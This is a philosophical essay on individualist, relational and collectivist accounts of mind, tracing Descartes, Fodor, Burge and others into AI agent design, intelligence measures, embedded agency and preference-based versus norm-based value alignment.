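# Individualist, Relational and Collectivist Accounts of Mind in AI Design

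## What the disagreement is about

Anyone who builds or judges an artificial intelligence works with some idea of what a mind is, and philosophers have offered three broad accounts. Individualist accounts, usually traced to René Descartes (1596–1650), hold that one could describe a mind, test it and judge its worth without mentioning any other mind. Relational accounts hold that thinking, and being a person at all, depend on relations with others. Collectivist accounts place much of intelligence or value in groups, cultures, markets and institutions.

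The choice among these accounts has practical consequences for value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, because that definition doesn't specify what counts as values. Suppose a hospital buys a program to draw up its nurses' rotas. The developers could estimate each nurse's shift preferences from her past choices and have the program satisfy them as far as it can. This is preference-based alignment, which targets a function estimated from individuals' choices or ratings. Or they could have the program follow the norms of the ward, the expectations that staff share and enforce on one another, such as that nobody works two Christmases in a row. This is norm-based alignment, which targets the norms, roles or institutions of the setting. The two programs might produce different rotas, and deciding which one is aligned requires taking a side on whether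 values are found in individuals' preferences or in the norms of the setting.

### What Descartes concluded

In the fourth part of his *Discourse on the Method of Rightly Conducting the Reason* (1637), Descartes resolves to treat as false whatever he can doubt, and finds that he cannot doubt his own existence while he is doubting. He concludes, "I think, therefore I am". That sentence alone establishes only that he exists, but he goes on to argue that he is "a substance whose whole essence or nature consists only in thinking", which needs no place and depends on nothing material, so his mind would remain everything it was even without his body. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) he adds that a body has parts while nobody can conceive of half a mind, and that a mind would stay the same mind even if all its thoughts, desires and perceptions changed.

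Readers have taken two ideas from this, and often treat them as one. The first is dualism, the claim that mind and body are different substances. The second is Cartesian individualism, the view that a mind, its thoughts and its reasoning can be fully characterised without reference to other minds or to society.

A person can hold either idea without the other. A neuroscientist who thinks that the mind simply is the brain has thrown out dualism. She may still believe that one brain in one skull is all there is to one mind, so that a perfect scan would leave out nothing about what its owner thinks. Chappell (2013), in *Knowledge of Persons*, holds that individualism is roughly the view that follows naturally from identifying mind with brain. A brain needs the right genes, nutrients and stimuli, and those are facts about one creature and its surroundings. A mind, Chappell thinks, typically needs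 dealings among several creatures. (That last claim is Chappell's premise, and an individualist will not grant it.)

Most people who reject dualism still picture the mind as self-contained. Even the theory of the extended mind, on which a notebook or a phone can be part of someone's mind, mostly keeps this picture. *The embodied, relational self* (2022), an article in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, points out that the theory's defenders still treat the mind as a bounded material system and argue only that it includes more material than people had supposed. AI developers can likewise treat a program as a unit with its own goals and test scores without believing in souls.

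Augustine, the North African bishop who wrote the *Confessions* around 400, held the opposite combination of views. He believed in an immaterial soul, but on Chappell's reading he was a thoroughly relational thinker, who thought that he would not exist unless God were already present in him, and that he could learn to speak as a baby only because he already shared desires and a natural language of gesture with the adults around him.

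The adjective "Cartesian" names the individualist tradition, but it is less clear whether Descartes himself was an individualist. In the *Discourse*, he argues that he could not have produced the idea of a perfect being himself, so God must have put it in him, and that the rule "what I conceive clearly and distinctly is true" is certain only because God exists. Modern readers tend to skip this part as an embarrassment. Chappell argues that Descartes' first readers would have recognised an essay in Augustine's manner, about a mind that discovers its dependence on God, and that the lonely reasoner of the textbooks might better be named after Thomas Hobbes. Chappell offers this as a reading alongside the standard one, without claiming that it is the only right one. Depending on God is not the same as depending on parents or neighbours, so even a devout Descartes could leave human society out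 of his account of the mind.

### Which comes first, the individual or the relation

Chappell contrasts individualism about persons with relationalism about persons. Individualism holds that individuals come first "both in the order of analysis and in the order of genesis". On this view, relations are things that already existing individuals may later enter into. Relationalism holds that every human starts as part of something shared, and that being a separate individual is an achievement that people learn from others and never quite finish on their own.

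The order of genesis concerns whether there was first an individual who then formed relationships, while the order of analysis concerns whether one can say what the individual *is* without mentioning those relationships. Evidence about the first may have no bearing on the second. Chappell quotes the psychologist Kenneth Kaye, who wrote in 1982 that infants do not enter into exchanges with adults as individual partners and become such partners only gradually, as a result of the exchanges. An individualist could accept this and still hold that the resulting individual can be described without reference to the exchanges, just as a surveyor can describe a finished house without mentioning the scaffolding needed to build it.

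Philosophers distinguish two kinds of dependence. X depends causally on Y if Y helped bring X about, and constitutively on Y if Y is part of what X is. For example, a banknote depends causally on the press that printed it, but it would still be money if the press burned down. It depends constitutively on its standing with the bank that issues it and the people who use it. If the bank withdraws the note and shops stop taking it, it is no longer money, even though the paper and ink have not changed.

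Almost nobody denies that minds depend causally on other people. *The embodied, relational self* gives the example of John Stuart Mill, a nineteenth-century liberal who thought that social conditions and education shape people's inner lives so thoroughly that there should be a science of how they do it. If accepting this causal dependence made an account relational, Mill's would be relational, and the word would not distinguish relational accounts from the liberal tradition that relational thinkers set out to correct. So a relational account has to make the constitutive claim that, for many people at least, some of their relationships are part of who they are.

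Much of the writing on the relational self moves from a causal claim about development, such as that people acquire rationality or the capacity for freedom only by living among others, to the constitutive claim that relationships are part of the self. *The embodied, relational self* notes that this step requires a further principle, roughly that whatever was a significant precondition for a person's most valued characteristics is itself part of that person. A second possible principle counts a trait as part of the self if it organises many of the person's other traits. Being a professor of philosophy, for instance, entails years of education, probably shapes how the professor sees herself, and fixes much of the likely course of her life. A third, drawn from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, holds that people form their own perspective through an inner conversation among attitudes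 they took over from parents and groups, and that a relationship belongs to the self when it enters a person's outlook in this way. A reader who rejects all three principles can accept the developmental evidence and remain an individualist.

The mind and the self may not be the same thing, although Descartes treated them as the same. The *Inquiry* article argues that they differ on a relational view of the self, because "part" means different things in the two debates. Something is part of a mind if it belongs to the physical system that carries out the thinking, and part of a self if it figures in a correct statement of who the person is. Being someone's daughter could be part of a woman's self without being a component of any system that thinks. Discovering that people think with the help of others would therefore not settle whether those others are part of who they are.

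Chappell's own argument is phenomenological. It describes how people experience one another and asks whether the description rings true, rather than drawing on brain science or developmental psychology. Chappell also draws an ethical conclusion from it. If individualists are right, there is nothing odd about deciding whether a creature is a person by checking whether it can reason, speak and have emotions. If persons exist only through relationships already in place, testing someone this way means stepping out of the relationship, which Chappell regards as a kind of moral offence. On this view, people accept others as persons first, usually because they are fellow humans, and then hope for and nurture rationality and speech in them. An individualist can answer that how people experience each other is separate from what they are. Chappell would reject that separation because she doubts that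 persons are anything "in themselves" apart from common life.

### Relational and collectivist accounts, and two more kinds of individualism

Relational and collectivist accounts are two different alternatives to the self-contained mind, though critics of that idea often treat them as one. A relational account says that a mind or person is partly made what it is by its relations to others. This could be true of two old friends who would each be a different person without the other, and it doesn't require the friendship itself to think. A collectivist account says that groups, cultures or markets themselves have intelligence or value beyond what their members have individually. This could be true of a stock exchange even if each trader were as self-sufficient as the thinker in Descartes's *Discourse*.

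The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit made a similar distinction in a 1992 essay on explanation in social theory, summarised in the blog post *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023). They separate the dispute between atomism and holism from the dispute between individualism and collectivism, and complain that people often conflate the two. Atomists, in their sense, think that a person's beliefs and rationality are fundamentally independent of the other members of her groups. This view is close to Cartesian individualism, and its denial is close to a relational account.

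"Individualism" and "collectivism" each have several meanings. In the social sciences, the disagreement is mostly about explanation. Methodological individualism holds that social facts should be explained by the states and choices of individuals, so an explanation of a bank run should describe what each depositor believed and did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* notes that some writers use "collectivism" simply for the opposing view, that explanations in terms of social wholes are indispensable, and it treats this as one of several disputes between individualists and holists. Normative individualism is the view that individuals, not groups, are what ultimately matters morally. On this view, if a nation or a language has a claim on anyone, the claim rests on what it does for particular people. An economist could follow methodological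 individualism all her working life and still reject normative individualism, because she thinks her country is worth dying for in its own right.

### Four questions

The dispute over minds and AI becomes easier to follow when one divides it into four questions.

1. What makes a thought the thought it is? It may be something about the thinker alone, or it may partly be facts about other people and the surrounding world. The thesis that facts outside a person's body help to fix what she is thinking goes by the name of externalism about content.
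2. Where does intelligence reside? One candidate is the individual brain or program. The others are groups, the stock of methods that a culture hands down, or a market in which prices bring together what many people know.
3. Whose values count? The candidates are individuals taken one at a time, people in their relationships, and communities as such.
4. What exactly should engineers align? They could work on a single system until it behaves well, or they could work on the arrangement in which it operates, including its users, the other systems it deals with and the rules over all of them.

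An answer to one of these questions does not commit anybody to an answer to the next. A philosopher might accept Tyler Burge's argument that what a patient believes about his arthritis depends partly on how other people use the word, which is a social answer to the question about thoughts. She can still hold that when a policy hurts someone, only the person hurt matters morally, and that "the community" has no welfare of its own.

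Critics usually class the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor as a communitarian, part of a movement that faults liberal philosophy for detaching people from their communities. Taylor complained that the debate between liberals and communitarians confuses the ontological question of what human beings are, which divides atomists from holists, with the question of what politics should favour, which divides individualists from collectivists. In a Japanese-language article on Taylor's theory of the self, Nakano (1998) argues that Taylor's own position is individualist in both its ethics and its account of human nature, while insisting that human agents exist only inside a society. Nakano calls this position "holistic individualism", a term that seems contradictory only if the two questions are confused.

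An economist might think that each trader's beliefs belong entirely to that trader, and also that the market price of wheat reflects more information about the harvest than any one trader has. She would then be an individualist about thoughts and a collectivist about intelligence. She may return to individuals when judging whether the market is good, by looking at who has enough to eat.

The question of what engineers should align is also separate from the question of whose values count. If every tenant and landlord in a city had a bargaining program that faithfully did what its owner wanted, rents might still swing wildly because of how the programs reacted to one another. A strict normative individualist, who cares only about how the tenants and landlords fare, would then have reason to work on the rules under which the programs bargain rather than on any single program. Someone with the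 opposite moral view, who believes that a small language deserves to survive for its own sake, whatever its remaining speakers would prefer, could try to serve that end by adjusting one translation program.

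## The case for treating a mind as complete in itself

The best-known argument for individualism about the mind comes from the first two of Descartes's *Meditations*, where he asks how much he would still know if everything outside his own mind were an illusion.

1. As in the *Discourse*, he treats whatever he can doubt as false. He need not go through his beliefs one by one, since undermining their source undermines them all.
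2. Most of his beliefs came through the senses, and the senses have sometimes deceived him.
3. That alone hardly casts doubt on something as plain as the paper in his hand. But he has dreamed of such things before, and no certain sign distinguishes waking from sleep. There may be no paper, and no hand.
4. Two and three make five even in a dream. A powerful enough deceiver could make him go wrong even there, so he supposes that such a being exists, and that the sky, the earth, all bodies and all other minds are illusions.
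5. The deceiver still needs somebody to deceive. "I am, I exist" is therefore true whenever he thinks it.
6. What is this "I"? He can suppose that he has no body, and so that he never eats or walks. He can't suppose away his thinking, because supposing is a kind of thinking. What he knows himself to be, so far, is a thing that thinks.

None of this establishes that his mind could exist without the rest. The sixth step concerns what he *knows* about himself, and Descartes admits in the Second Meditation that the things he is supposing not to exist might, for all he knows, be identical with the self he is aware of. In the *Discourse* he had concluded at once that he could exist without a body, but in the *Meditations* he waits until the Sixth Meditation, where he adds the premise that if he can clearly and distinctly understand one thing apart from another, God could make the one exist without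 the other. He understands his mind as thinking and unextended, and his body as extended and unthinking, so he concludes that his mind could exist without his body.

The standard objection is that people may be able to doubt or conceive of two things separately only because they know too little about them. This doesn't show that the two can exist separately. Someone can be sure that the Morning Star exists and doubt that the Evening Star does, although both are the planet Venus. The theologian Antoine Arnauld, whose objections Descartes printed along with the book, gave the example of a student who sees clearly that a triangle is right-angled but still doubts Pythagoras's theorem, even though no right-angled triangle could exist without satisfying it. Descartes replied that he can understand a mind, unlike a property of a triangle, as a complete thing. But this doesn't remove Arnauld's worry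 that Descartes's knowledge of his own mind might be incomplete in the same way as the student's knowledge of the triangle.

The argument has the same gap if we replace the body with other people. "I can doubt that anyone else exists" does not imply "my thoughts would be the same if nobody else had ever existed". An individualist needs another argument for the second claim, preferably one that doesn't rely on God or an immaterial soul.

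### Psychology without the surroundings

*Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1980), makes a case for treating a mind as complete in itself. The paper, which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, begins with an assumption that Fodor thought most cognitive psychologists shared. On this assumption, to think that Marvin is melancholy is to have a certain relation to an inner representation that means that Marvin is melancholy. To hope that he is melancholy is to have a different relation to the same representation.

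Fodor then adds a stronger claim, that mental processes are computations. A computation operates on symbols according to their form (roughly, their shape), regardless of what they mean or whether they are true. He calls this the formality condition, and concedes that he can't define "formal" exactly. His example is a machine that answers baseball questions. When asked which National League pitcher had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, it prints "Robin Roberts, who won 28". It would work the same way if "Robin Roberts" were the name of a racehorse.

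If the mind is a computer of this kind, its senses are devices that write reports about the surroundings into its memory, and its processing depends only on those reports. The processing would be the same whether the reports came from working eyes and ears or from Descartes's demon. A psychologist can therefore study the processing without studying the surroundings. Fodor calls this approach methodological solipsism, a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

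Fodor thought that AI researchers already treated the mind as complete in itself, whatever they said about it. In 1971 Terry Winograd described a program that stacked blocks on command, made simple plans and answered typed questions about what it had done. The blocks didn't exist, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory as it would have been if they did, and the program ran just as well. Fodor called it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot".

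By "solipsism" Fodor meant a way of doing research, not the belief that nothing exists outside one's own mind. *Methodological solipsism reconsidered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1985) acknowledges this difference, even though it is a critical reply. Fodor accepts that thoughts are about things in the world, and that what makes a thought about the pitcher Robin Roberts a thought about him is probably how he and the thinker are causally related. Fodor's individualism covers how people reason and why they act, but not what their thoughts refer to.

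The main support for treating a mind as complete in itself comes from how people explain actions. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, not knowing that she is his mother. In one sense he wants to marry his mother, but anyone who predicted his behaviour from that description would get it badly wrong, because what he does depends on how he represents her to himself. Facts that don't affect his representations don't help explain the courtship, even if they matter later.

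Fodor allows in principle for a second branch of psychology that studies the relations between thoughts and the world, but he thinks nobody will ever build it. He argues that its laws about people who think of salt would have to describe salt as chemistry does, as sodium chloride, and that the same would go for everything else people can think about. Psychologists would therefore have to wait until all the other sciences were complete. This seems too pessimistic. Researchers can already study one relation between people and their environment, how reliably they recognise salt by taste, without a finished chemistry.

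Fodor also raises a difficulty for his own view. Suppose Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill". The two representations have the same form, but Sam may be right and Misha wrong, so in the ordinary sense they believe different things. Fodor therefore keeps both ways of classifying beliefs, the formal one to explain why the two men behave alike and the ordinary one to keep track of who is right.

### Doubles and their causal powers

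By the time Fodor published *Psychosemantics* in 1987, Putnam and Tyler Burge had persuaded many philosophers that two physically identical people could have different thoughts because their surroundings or their communities' use of words differed. Fodor answered with an argument from causal powers, which Egan (1991) sets out and then rebuts in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*.

In one thought experiment, a woman lives where the lakes hold water, and her double, alike down to the last particle, lives where the lakes hold a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. Each says, "I desire a glass of water." Fodor holds that sciences classify things by their causal powers, meaning the effects they would have in every situation the laws of nature allow, and that a thing's causal powers depend on its inner structure. The two women have the same inner structure, so they would make the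 same movements in any given situation. A science of behaviour should therefore class their desires together.

Fodor thinks it is a mistake to classify a person's desires by the chemistry of the local lakes, and he compares it to an invented physics. In this physics, every particle in the universe is an H-particle while a certain dime of his lies heads up and a T-particle while it lies tails up. He can change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime. No physicist would bother with these labels, because they make no difference to what a particle does.

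An opponent might object that the women do behave differently, since one asks for water and the other asks for something else. Fodor replies that their brain states would then also have different effects, and so would have to count as different kinds of brain state, which is absurd when the two brains are identical.

Egan replies with the example of two answering machines. One, designed for the singles market, plays "I love you. Please leave a message." The other, at the Isle of View Hotel, plays "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The machines are physically identical and produce the same sounds, but a linguist would rightly say that they give different messages because their contexts differ. Likewise, the two women could perform different acts with identical brains. Fodor's answer works only if identical brains guarantee identical behaviour, however one describes that behaviour, which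 is the point in dispute.

Sciences also don't always classify by inner structure. Egan points out that geologists separate igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origin, and that if an animal exactly like a pterodactyl evolved today from different ancestors, biologists would call it a new species. On her account, the trouble with H-particles is that the label explains nothing. Fodor had also complained that distant liquids would need some magical way of acting on the mind without touching the body. But his opponents claim that the lake matters to how one should classify what is in the head, not that it *causes* a difference there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the example of a surgeon making a mark on the skin that is exactly like a mosquito bite but isn't one.

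Egan is equally critical of the other side. She takes up an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, a diary that reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." Readers understand why the diarist didn't swim even if they don't know which of the two planets she lives on, so a separate explanation for each planet would add nothing.

She also disputes Burge's claim that David Marr's theory of vision, a leading piece of computational psychology, depends on facts about the environment. Marr wanted to explain how the visual system gets from flat images to solid shapes. Part of the explanation is a built-in assumption that moving things are usually rigid, which lets the system work out an object's shape from a few views. In a world where most things changed shape as they moved, the assumption would give bad results, but the mechanism Marr's theory describes would be the same.

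She concludes that it depends on what the psychologist is trying to explain. A theory of the mechanism behind some ability will probably leave out the mind's surroundings, while a theory of how people act in a particular setting, as in social psychology, will probably include them. That seems right, and it gives individualists less than they wanted. They can study a mind on its own for certain purposes, but it doesn't follow that they can fully describe what the mind is thinking without mentioning anything outside it. Fodor had hoped to define a "narrow" content that physical doubles would always share. By 1994, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had decided that cognitive science could probably do without it.

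### Knowing what one thinks

Individualists are on stronger ground with first-person knowledge. A woman who is thinking that water is wet normally knows that she is thinking it, without looking out of the window or asking anyone. If nothing outside her helps to make the thought what it is, there is nothing outside her to check. (This can't be the whole explanation. Her digestion is inside her too, and she knows very little about it.)

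In 1991 the philosopher Michael McKinsey used this to argue against externalism about content. If externalism is true, a person can think about water only if her environment contains water, or at least other people who talk about it. Philosophers claim to have discovered this by reasoning about imaginary cases, so she can work it out by reflection alone. She can also know by reflection alone that she is thinking about water. She can therefore deduce that water, or a community of speakers, exists outside her. But nobody can find out what the external world contains just by reflecting, so either externalism is false or she doesn't have this kind of direct knowledge of her own thoughts.

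Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye reply that the deduction needs one more premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the woman would also have to know that her concept of water is a simple one that succeeds in naming a natural substance. She can't learn this by reflection alone, so she can't complete the deduction that way. If she and everyone around her had only ever hallucinated a clear liquid coming out of the taps, her concept would feel the same to her but would name nothing.

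The reply blocks the absurd result, though it leaves her unable to tell by reflection what sort of concept she is using. Individualists can fairly say that their account is simpler here. Burge offers another account of how she knows her own thoughts. He argues that "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the very thought it describes, so she can't misdescribe it even if her surroundings helped give it its content.

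### Thinking alone and disagreeing

Two years later, McKinsey's *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* (1993) defended the solitary thinker more directly. McKinsey imagines a doctor named Arthur who studies a painful inflammation of the joints and forms the concept of arthritis by himself, before anyone has a word for it. Arthur believes that arthritis is painful, and how other people talk can't be part of what makes this his belief, because nobody else talks about arthritis. Burge had relied on a patient who only half understands the word, and McKinsey answers that such a case shows at most that people depend on their community for concepts they haven't mastered.

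McKinsey also imagines that rheumatologists vote one evening to make "arthritis" cover ailments of the muscles and bones as well as the joints. Everyone hears the news on television except one man, who has gone to bed early. McKinsey finds it absurd to suppose that this man wakes up with different beliefs because his neighbours now use the word differently.

Individualism easily explains how a dissenter can disagree with everyone around her and still make sense. A reformer who says that her society's idea of a fair trial is wrong must mean something by "fair" that her society's current usage doesn't settle, or she would merely be mistaken about the word.

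McKinsey's individualism has limits. He grants that beliefs about London or water involve things outside the believer. Arthur also learned from teachers what joints and inflammation are, though an individualist will say this dependence is only causal. A bigger problem is that few people understand "inflation" or "virus" as well as Arthur understands his disease, so the exception McKinsey allows for half-understood concepts may cover much of ordinary thought.

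Descartes thought that people could learn from others and still judge independently. In a letter to Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia dated 18 August 1645, he agreed with the Roman philosopher Seneca that people should use their own judgement instead of following custom. But he also advised seeking out the ablest people and examining their opinions for oneself, since many who can't find the right path alone will recognise it when someone points it out.

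### What Descartes told Elisabeth about society

Descartes's letter to Elisabeth of 15 September 1645 is the best test of the common charge that he ignored society altogether. She had asked how to strengthen the understanding so as to judge what is best in every action of life, and he replied with a list of truths worth knowing, including God's existence, the soul's ability to exist without the body, and the vast size of the universe. He then added that each of us is a separate person with somewhat separate interests, but ought to remember that "he couldn't survive on his own" and that he is part of the universe, and more particularly of this state, this society and this family. Each person, Descartes wrote, should always put the interests of the whole before his own.

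Descartes thinks it would be wrong to accept a great harm to bring one's relatives or country a slight benefit, and that a man who is worth more than the rest of his city would be wrong to sacrifice himself to save it. But he also thinks that someone who saw everything in relation to himself would have no true friendship or virtue, and that seeing oneself as part of something larger is the source of the most heroic actions.

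On 30 September Elisabeth asked how people could weigh their own losses against the public's gains when they have a much clearer idea of their own losses. She argued that an arrogant person will overrate himself and a modest one will underrate himself. Descartes conceded on 6 October that reason doesn't say exactly how far to go, and told her that satisfying one's conscience was enough. He added that God has joined people so tightly together that even a prudent man who thought only of himself would ordinarily do all he could for others, as long as he lived at a time when morals were not corrupt.

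So the charge fails as a description of his ethics, but it has more force against his theory of mind. People who cannot survive alone depend on others causally, and the ties he lists (where a person lives, his oath of allegiance and his birth) belong to a human being with a body and a home. Nothing in the letter suggests that Elisabeth's *thoughts* would be different thoughts without other people. Even love fits this pattern. According to a note in the English edition of the letters, Descartes takes joining oneself to a loved person to mean considering oneself and that person as two parts of a single whole, which each mind does for itself.

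In his few remarks on politics, Descartes also favours the work of a single mind. *Politics Disavowed* points to a passage in the *Discourse* where he prefers cities laid out by one engineer to old towns that grew by chance, and praises Sparta for getting its laws from one man, Lycurgus. Llinàs Begon (2024), in *Disponer de verdaderos filósofos es el mayor bien*, which draws on two of the letters to Elisabeth, concludes that Descartes's system has no room for a theory of politics, but that his philosophy and politics can't be separated.

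## The single agent in AI design and the alignment methods built on it

Fodor described a mind that works on whatever its senses write into its memory. AI researchers design programs on much the same plan. An agent receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, and everything outside the agent, including people, counts as surroundings. Researchers inherited this plan from several older fields. Psychologists had tested people one at a time since the early twentieth century, control engineers had studied a single controller steering a machine, and economists had studied a single consumer getting the most from a budget. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised the whole subject around the "intelligent agent" in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook.

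### One agent and its score

Legg and Hutter (2007) turned this plan into a definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared the definitions that psychologists had proposed, concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed this mathematically.

1. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1.
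2. The reward conveys the goal. A machine may not understand language, so Legg and Hutter borrow the method of an animal trainer, who can't explain a trick to a dog but can hand out treats.
3. The agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total never exceeds 1.
4. The overall score adds up the agent's scores in every such environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones.

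Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in only one fairly complicated environment. A crude program scores higher if it keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, because it beats random guessing in almost every environment.

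The weighting is disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data) to justify the weights.

An IQ score compares someone with a reference group. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure of intelligence, with no comparison to other people, because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others. They see no conflict between their view and that of the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who describes intelligence as the combination of abilities someone needs "for survival and advancement within a particular culture", because they treat culture as part of the agent's environment.

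Someone who thinks that a culture supplies part of a person's intelligence would draw the agent's boundary elsewhere. The mathematics allows this because it places no limits on what goes on inside an agent. A law firm, with its library and thirty partners, could be the agent, but it would have to be a single agent with one stream of rewards.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell used the name "standard model" for the idea that a machine is intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, which people supply. He finds the same idea in economics, statistics and control theory. He thinks it is dangerous because people are bad at stating what they want, and a capable machine that pursues a badly stated objective can do great harm. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Russell's remedy changes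 how the machine gets its objective but keeps the single agent.

### What agent-foundations writers mean by "Cartesian"

Agent foundations is the branch of AI theory that studies what an ideal reasoner would be like. A common starting point is Hutter's AIXI, an imaginary agent that gets the highest possible score on the universal measure but that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

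Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain what is odd about such an agent by describing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no screen or controller, and she is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She can also think about and alter herself, because she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. AIXI resembles Alexei, but any real machine resembles Emmy.

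Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". Other writers call the boundary around a dualistic agent "Cartesian". *The Problem with AIXI* describes a "Cartesian barrier" that only sensory and action data can cross, and lists "immortalism" among its symptoms. A program like AIXI could not foresee that an anvil dropped on its computer would end it, because its model of the world doesn't include that computer.

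When agent-foundations writers object to a "Cartesian" boundary, they mean one between an agent and the physical world, including its own hardware. In "Cartesian individualism", the word refers to separating a mind from other minds. A robot alone on Mars that understood its own circuits would have no Cartesian boundary in the first sense, but an individualist could still describe its mind without mentioning anybody else. Conversely, a chatbot might have no model of its own hardware even if its words get their meaning from how English speakers use them. Alignment Forum's *Embedded Agency* stresses that agents are made of parts such as bits and atoms, which is a reason to reject dualism. Someone can accept this and still be an individualist, as can a neuroscientist who thinks the mind is the brain.

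Removing the boundary makes it harder to say what a decision is. Suppose an agent that wants money can take either $5 or $10. One common way to evaluate an option is to estimate what will probably happen given that the agent takes it. But if the agent has studied its own program and is certain that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, so evaluating the $5 option requires dividing zero by zero.

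An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that takes the $5 if it can prove that taking the $10 would leave it with less. With enough time, it finds a proof that taking the $10 would get it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, and the agent never takes the $10.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, tried to measure the intelligence of agents under physical limits. In one of their set-ups, an agent has a fixed amount of time to choose each action, and takes a default action if it hasn't finished. Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach still relies on a designer who looks at the world from outside and picks an agent to put in it.

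*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent as well as its environment. Such an agent predicts its own behaviour along with everyone else's, so its own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. A trading program about to cut a price can infer that a near-copy at a rival firm will probably do the same. The agent's predictions will converge on the truth if it gave some probability to the true universe from the start. This condition is hard to meet because an agent much smaller than its universe may be unable to store an accurate description of it.

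An individualist can accept all of this. The other agents matter to the trading program because its own choice is evidence about them, but that doesn't make them part of what it thinks.

Other theorists keep a boundary but let the modeller choose where to put it. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) represents an agent's options as the rows of a table, the environment's as the columns, and the results as the cells, with rules for translating one table into another. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopts these tables as a compromise, on the grounds that embedded models describe real agents more accurately but make ideal agents hard to approximate. The mathematics can describe a household as a mother making choices with her family as the environment, or as a family making choices with the weather as the environment, and it doesn't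 favour either description.

### Who is intelligent, and who takes the test

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) examine definitions of artificial general intelligence (machine intelligence that rivals human intelligence) and distinguish two individualist assumptions. Ontological individualism holds that the bearer of intelligence is an individual person or system. They use "methodological individualism" to mean measuring intelligence by having each agent work alone, which is different from the rule of the same name about explaining social facts. Most AI benchmarks reflect both assumptions, since developers give one model a set of tasks to do alone and publish its score.

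People can reject one assumption and keep the other. A researcher could have a model work with other agents and still credit the result to that model. She could also regard a research team as intelligent as a group and still test it in isolation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects ontological individualism. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares future machines with humanity's combined intellectual capability as well as with single humans, and he treats firms, academic communities and gossip networks as ways of increasing intelligence. Yet he still sees single agents as a source of danger, and he popularized the example of a single machine that turns the world into paperclips because that is its goal.

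Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that these assumptions affect what developers build. A laboratory that wants to match one clever person will have different aims from one that wants to match a society, although they admit it is hard to picture what the second laboratory would produce. They also suggest that many unexpected harms from AI systems arose because developers tested the systems on tasks that ignored the social setting. This is plausible, but they don't compare systems tested alone with systems tested in social settings.

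Even critics of mainstream AI often assume a single agent. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, wants researchers to learn from animals instead of decision theory, but still defines general intelligence as the ability of "an autonomous agent" to exploit its environment.

The standard model also includes what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the instrumentality thesis, which holds that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. On this view, making a machine more intelligent doesn't make it a better judge of which goals are worth pursuing, so people have to give it the right goals.

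### Learning what one person wants

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, note that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should specify what they want to align and to what. Researchers who worry about social harms often want to align a system together with the setting in which people use it. The main technical methods usually align one AI system to preferences estimated from one or more people.

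In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell described how a program could learn a person's goals by watching her. Normally a designer supplies a reward and the program works out how to behave. Here the program observes the behaviour and works out a reward that would make it sensible. The behaviour alone never determines the reward. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever the person does.

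The program also needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018 that the same behaviour fits both someone who pursues a goal perfectly and someone who has the opposite goal and always makes the worst choice for achieving it. The program needs information about people's beliefs too. Without information about what Oedipus believed about Jocasta, a program that observed him courting her would wrongly conclude that he wanted to marry his mother.

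A person's behaviour can also depend on what others expect of her. Suppose a nurse volunteers to work every Christmas because a colleague has small children. A program that treats her choices as evidence of her own preferences will keep giving her Christmas shifts after the colleague has left. An individualist designer can fix this by adding the colleague's situation to the data. A relational critic will reply that the nurse's preference was never a fact about her alone.

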